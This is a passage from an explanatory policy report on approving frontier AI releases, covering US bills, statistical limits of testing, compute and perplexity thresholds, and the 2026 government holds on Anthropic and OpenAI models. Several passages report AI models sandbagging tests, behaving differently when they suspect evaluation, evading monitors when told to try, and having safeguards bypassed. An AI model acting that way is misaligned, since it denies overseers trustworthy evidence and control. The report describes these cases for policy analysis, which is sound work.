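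The Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators without licences or standards would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The Gujarat trial suggests that this fear is reasonable. Hashim does think the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, and prefers them to those in FRONTIER's July version.

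The same test result could keep a model off the market under one proposal and have no effect under another. Suppose a tester finds that a model can guide a trained biologist through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, but nobody has evidence that anyone is planning to do this. Under MONITOR, the authority can withhold approval until the developer fixes the problem. Under SAFE, the model fails if the government's standards cover this ability, and the Secretary can block it if they don't. Under FRONTIER, the government has the power to act, but the model hasn't plainly broken any federal standard, so the developer could more easily dispute the government's decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, which might be impossible without a known plot.

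### Can tests support these decisions?

The test result in that example was clear, but tests are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack has the ability, but a model with the same ability may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

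Rare behaviour adds a statistical problem. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability q each time it runs, independently of the other runs. The chance that testers see nothing wrong in n runs is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If testers see nothing wrong in n runs, they can be 95% confident that the chance of a bad run is below roughly 3/n, the value at which n clean runs in a row would have a 5% probability. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance of a bad run is probably below 1 in 1,000. That would be reassuring if the worst outcome were a rude answer. But if customers then run the model a billion times a year, the evidence is still compatible with a million bad runs a year.

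The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. If suspicion made a model behave better, only the remaining 4% of runs would reveal much about ordinary use. That would leave 120 of 3,000 clean runs, and the upper limit on q would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40.

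The 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed how the model behaved. A model may suspect it is being tested and carry on as before. It may also have the same suspicion when a real customer is using it, in which case the suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. Testers can investigate both possibilities by comparing suspicious runs with the rest and by measuring how often the suspicion arises in ordinary use. Until they do, an authority would be unwise to treat good behaviour in an alignment test as strong evidence of safety.

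Tests of capability are somewhat more reliable, particularly if testers can retrain a model to bring out its full abilities. An authority can assess what a model could do in the wrong hands and whether its safeguards withstand attacks by experts. It has much less evidence about whether a model would act against its developer's wishes unprompted.

With tests this weak, the burden of proof would decide many cases. An authority would refuse almost every frontier model if it required proof of safety, whereas a court that required proof of imminent catastrophe would hardly ever block one. A sensible authority would accept weaker evidence and compensate by imposing conditions, such as restricted access at first. Even so, in the earlier invented example with a 1% chance of catastrophe, requiring approval was worthwhile only if the authority caught about half of the dangerous models. There is no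 good estimate of how many it would catch with today's tests.

### Capture, political pressure and lost benefits

Regulatory capture could happen in two ways. Large companies may welcome an expensive licence because it keeps competitors out, which is one way to read OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023. Companies may also weaken a regime until it requires little of them, which Carpenter has elsewhere called corrosive capture.

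For the most advanced models, the worry about competitors is fairly weak. A company that can spend billions of dollars on AI development can afford an application, and a high threshold exempts small companies. The second kind of capture is harder to prevent. An agency has to learn about frontier AI from people who have worked on it, most of whom have worked for a handful of companies. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September, which included ARI, asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. This would help, but the officials writing the standards would still need the companies' data. Lighter rules have the same problem, since the state disclosure laws closely follow industry practice.

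Political misuse may be the more pressing danger in the United States. A Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and could delay a model because its developer had criticised the administration, or speed up approval for a political ally. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than a government that cannot enforce rules against everyone. If Mowshowitz is right, the demanding court procedure makes sense as a way for Anthropic to protect itself, though it would protect a reckless developer equally well.

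Officials can already apply pressure without a licensing law, as the interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 showed, and a statute would at least give companies a way to appeal. ARI asks for "a fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a deployment. But a licensing law would also give officials a say over every covered release, including the many they would otherwise have ignored, so appeals would have to be fast enough to help a company whose model may be out of date within a year.

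An approval regime would also deprive the public of some benefits by delaying models or wrongly refusing them. Part of the loss would be to safety, because software flaws would stay open while defenders waited for a model that could help find and repair them. Conditional approval can reduce this loss by letting defenders use the model first, much as Anthropic initially restricted Mythos.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. An American authority could stop a company from selling a foreign model in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading published weights. If a foreign developer released an equally capable open-weight model six months later, refusing to approve the American one would have delayed access to those capabilities by only about six months. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used the time, but the benefit would be smaller than a simple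 calculation of avoided harm would suggest.

### Free speech and other constitutional limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning orders or licensing schemes that stop speech before anyone hears it. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. The judge in the Garcia case was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Published weights raise a different question, because a developer chooses to share them but people don't read them as they would a book.

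The closest precedents concern encryption software, which people once needed a US government licence to export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does when someone runs it. An approval authority would rely heavily on that distinction and say that it was testing what a model can do, regardless of the opinions the model expresses.

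If a court treated release as fully protected speech, MONITOR would probably be the hardest to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a licensing board must promptly go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the ruling had to be brief. An ordinary approval regime does nearly the opposite, since the applicant has the burden of proof and must wait. Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to petition a judge and prove its case, would fit *Freedman* much better.

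Courts sometimes accept a restraint on publication when the danger is grave enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case only after similar information had appeared elsewhere. A refusal to release a model because it could help build a weapon would presumably be more likely to survive in court than a refusal based on misinformation, because the second is much closer to regulating opinion.

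Private verifiers raise a separate constitutional problem, because Congress may not give government power to private bodies without official supervision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company helped run a federal telecommunications fund, partly because the agency kept the power to make final decisions. A law like MONITOR or FRONTIER would be safest from constitutional challenge if verifiers only advised and an official made the decision. The official would need enough expertise to disagree with the verifier, and enough staff to decide quickly if a court insisted on short deadlines.

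## Can compute or capability thresholds pick out the right models?

No authority could test every AI model as thoroughly as approval requires, and most models are too weak to do serious harm. A rule about frontier models therefore needs a threshold to determine which models it covers, usually before anyone has tested them.

A threshold can cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and both errors do more harm when the rule requires approval before release than when it only requires disclosure. If the threshold covers a harmless model, a disclosure duty makes the developer write an unnecessary report, at a cost of perhaps $2 million. Under an approval regime with the invented figures used earlier, delay and the risk of a wrong refusal cost society $1 billion, or 500 times as much. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, regulators don't get a report under a disclosure law, but under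 an approval regime the developer can sell the model without the review that was supposed to stop it. Developers also have more to gain from staying just below the threshold when models above it need approval.

### Counting the operations

Most frontier laws use training compute. For an ordinary language model, developers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

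A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than a fifth of California's 10²⁶. The model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold on the same data.

A model's design can greatly change the compute estimate. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, and N then counts only the active part. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same data, just under the European threshold. Lawmakers also have to specify which training counts. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks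 such as coding and the developer adjusts it towards whatever succeeded.

### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler made the standard case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. Large runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. They are also expensive, so a compute threshold leaves out small developers without a written exemption. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and did not think it could determine which precautions a model needs.

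California law reflects similar priorities. When the state reviews its definitions, officials must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The current definition of a frontier developer, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, includes anyone who has started a training run and intends to exceed the compute threshold, so it applies earlier than a threshold based on test results could.

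In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Better data, further training and extra computation when the model is used all add ability that the original compute count leaves out. She favoured thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. Both papers treat compute as a rough proxy for risk and differ mainly on how rough it is and how long a fixed threshold stays useful.

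### How the line has drifted

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, calls this an increase in software efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in two years, and will fall below the EU's line about five weeks after that. The threefold rate is close to the one Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which had the compute requirement halving about every eight months. The 10²⁶ figure goes back at least to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. At this rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP then would have needed about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both lines.

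The best evidence that this has become a practical problem came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. SB 53 does not count a model below 10²⁶ FLOP as a frontier model, so on McCandlish's figures it did not require a transparency report for most of the year's new Claude models.

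Some of the strongest models may still be above the line. Commenters in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that the count includes reinforcement learning, but that "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks some of them took less than 10²⁶. If a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of three, Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to hide holds only for a regulator with access to the developer's records or data centres.

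Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many models exceed each compute threshold, because the large labs usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, partly by estimating their compute itself. There is no comparable count for 10²⁶ FLOP that includes models from 2026.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold ten times lower makes up for only about 2.1 years of drift, so legislators would soon have to move it again. A lower threshold also covers more harmless models, which is a small burden under a disclosure law but could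 be a large one under an approval regime.

### Ability that the training count leaves out

Distillation can produce a capable model from a small training run. The developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student 5 × 10²⁴. On a plain reading of California's law, the teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total. The student could inherit much of the teacher's ability and still fall below both thresholds. A law could close this gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but a regulator would then need to know whose outputs were in the training data. That is difficult to establish when a developer has collected them from a rival's public service.

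Developers can also add ability after training by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 4 × 10¹⁶ to work through a hard problem for 100,000 tokens. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases. After a billion 100,000-token responses, the model would have used more than twice as much compute in operation as in training.

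The effect of these methods shows up in capability scores. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale, has grown 90% faster since April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning. California's compute count includes reinforcement learning but not the working that models write out before answering.

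### Measuring the company instead

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by basing its rules on the developer instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier rules according to a company's spending on AI research and development rather than the compute used for any one model. Accounts are easier to check than training runs, and a company cannot escape the rules by splitting its work among several smaller models. Such a rule can also cover internal deployment and company-wide security.

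American laws mostly combine the two approaches, as SB 53 does with its compute and revenue thresholds. The June 2026 federal draft went further and exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Revenue is a poor sign of danger in a young industry. A start-up could raise $3 billion, train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still have no revenue, so the draft's frontier duties would not have applied to it. Spending is a better measure, since the start-up would have to pay for its chips. But neither measure identifies a criminal who has stolen a model, or someone who cheaply removes the safeguards from an open-weight one.

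Company thresholds suit disclosure duties and audits, which concern how a developer behaves, but are less suited to approving releases. If every release by a large company needed permission, Google would have to apply even for a small translation model that no one considers dangerous.

### Drawing the line at what a model can do

A threshold on tested capability comes closest to what legislators care about. They could, for example, require approval for any model that can break into a well-defended company network, regardless of how much compute was used to train it or whether it was distilled from another model.

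Nobody knows a model's score on a capability test until the model exists, which is too late for a rule about training. The score may also be too low if the model underperforms or behaves differently because the prompts look like a test. Even when scores are accurate, a test becomes less useful for telling models apart as they improve. On MMLU, a long-established language model test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. GPT-4o then reached 88.7% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. A legal threshold of 90% would have separated GPT-4o from GPT-4.1, though their scores differ by only 1.5 points, and every strong model since would have passed it.

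Models have improved even faster on cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. They did so in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

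The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start, so the results do not show that they could break into a defended company as reliably. The timing is still a problem for legislators. A law passed in April that set its threshold at the hardest range would have covered no models for months, and then two within a short time. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month lead time is more than twice as long as models took to get from the easiest result to the hardest.

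The jump from no successes to success in every run also means that a threshold set at the hardest test gives little warning. Regulators would do better to set several thresholds of increasing difficulty, with the first low enough to trigger closer testing before a model becomes dangerous. They would also have to keep building harder tests.

### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that might stay useful for longer. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using perplexity to compare models across companies and to set common limits on development (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase (reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how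 much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

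and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower score is better.

Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear as the loss enters the range of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This amounts to a cap on ability, though it is voluntary for now.

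Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute threshold no longer applies but a perplexity limit still does. OpenAI's own figures suggest how much this could matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's models would take about eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which would leave little time to evaluate them.

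Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as a limit, mainly because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal capability index.

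| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, made a similar point about OpenAI's graph, where pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would barely have distinguished between the two models.

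Kaplan also thinks that a limit would be easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the safer stage of training could therefore shift effort to a riskier stage.

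A perplexity limit forbids models whose perplexity is too low, so a developer near the limit has an incentive to raise the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z and so assigns it a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, even though the model may be extremely capable. Any auditor would notice this trick, but others are subtler, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as a trick.

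Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first model's loss is 0.9 per token and the second's is 0.69, which appears to be inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if every company used the same text. But OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so for now only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

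Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, a perplexity limit that developers obeyed honestly could at most halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow even less, because developers would put more money into the remaining ways of improving models once the limit ruled out others.

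The proposal still has some value despite these problems. Pachocki himself listed among its challenges that it neglects later training and that labs are hard to compare, and he wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall ability would have caught o3. Evasion of monitoring and the speedup of AI research are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to address, but they are harder to measure.

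### Using more than one line

The table compares the four measures using the tests in California's law.

| Threshold | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Only with access to records or data centres | Better algorithms, distillation and longer thinking at the time of use |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | New companies, if the test is revenue; thieves and people who modify open models |
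| Tested capability | No | Yes, if they can test the model | Underperformance, and tests that wear out |
| Perplexity | Developers can forecast it | Only with access to the pretrained model | Reinforcement learning, and deliberately bad scores |

These gaps all matter less in a disclosure law than in an approval requirement. An approval rule should probably use compute or spending to determine who must submit a model for testing, and the test results to determine whether the model needs permission. Heim and Koessler's first filter would then be used only as they intended. The filter should be low, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, because a short test of a harmless model costs far less than a full review. Officials should also be able to require testing for a distilled model that falls below it.

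The thresholds also need updating. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only recommend, so the 10²⁶ threshold will stay in place until the legislature votes to change it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, each year of delay lets through models that are three times as compute-efficient as those of the year before.

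## What happened when governments held AI models back?

In the summer of 2026, the US government kept two companies' newest models from general use for two or three weeks each. Congress had not passed a law requiring approval, and the president had just signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass an official assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. These restrictions provide most of the practical evidence about rules that decide whether AI may be released, although nobody designed them as experiments.

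### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was mainly about hacking. According to Mondaq, the order was a response to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped it in May during an internal dispute.

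The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access to models. As part of the testing, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and could help officials choose those partners. The public might wait longer. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

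The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the danger. The criteria are narrow because the tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

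### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was meant for vetted organisations doing defensive work. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through this programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

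At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

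The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify some software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Officials and the company disagree about how serious this was. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI. The administration also maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Politico reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according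 to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

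If Anthropic is right, shutting Fable down took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic chose and ran these comparisons, and the government has not published its own. Officials might also reasonably have worried that if researchers could find a narrow bypass within three days of launch, a determined attacker would find a broader one in three months.

Other observers suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and these observers saw the June letter as further punishment. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports the less sympathetic view of Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who thought a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

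Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly eased the restrictions on 26 June, letting Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his second letter, of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

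The known technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what satisfied the department. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The result for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because the reason for the shutdown was its fear that they would fail.

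The restriction also had a downside for security. Defenders lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer than the first American partners. Meanwhile, attackers could still use every other model on the market.

### Was using Fable an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the law allowed this. Under export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. But Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without ever seeing the model's weights. Commerce's export bureau had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

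The department could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as having the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy much of the model's ability. That argument is harder to make under the existing rules, which exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of export even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in named countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

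The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court is less likely to ever decide whether the order was lawful. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. He said the law did not require it, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve letters of this kind. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress described the order as a significant new use of export powers. If the order was lawful, the government can already take almost any American model off the market within hours.

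### OpenAI's staggered release

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

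*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 with around 20 organisations on 26 June. OpenAI sent the government their names and received feedback. It did not think the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an attack in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but never produced a working one.

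CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had planned two more weeks of attack-testing by humans before the launch, so the request may have delayed the model by much less than 13 days. Outsiders do not know what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

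Officials also disagree about whether OpenAI needed permission. When Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But Lutnick had reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

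### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* notes that the June order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself.

The known details of the framework come from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Various officials carry out the review instead of a single office. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

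The limit on employees is surprising because it restricts internal deployment, which most release rules do not cover. But it may have little effect, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then staff could have been using them for months.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds because nobody can reverse their release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, observes that the framework also excludes the Chinese models that most worry Washington, although a voluntary American review would have had little influence over them anyway. Some open-source developers are unhappy about being excluded because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

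### GPT-6 and the later Claude models

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI itself had slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities.

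GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated below critical, had therefore spent almost two weeks in a preview requested by the government, while a more dangerous model was due to reach paying customers sooner. OpenAI would argue that its safeguards had improved. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stronger resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and new monitoring for cases where the model acts against its instructions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to try. Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell how much, if at all, the federal review influenced the decision to release Astra.

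Anthropic has kept its two-version arrangement. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to everyone and invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. These applicants go through Anthropic's own verification programmes, whereas in June the Commerce Department approved a list of Mythos users.

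The UK AI Security Institute has had uneven access to models before their release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give the institute an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. A government that relies on voluntary access may lose it just before a release.

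### Is an informal gate worse than a statutory one?

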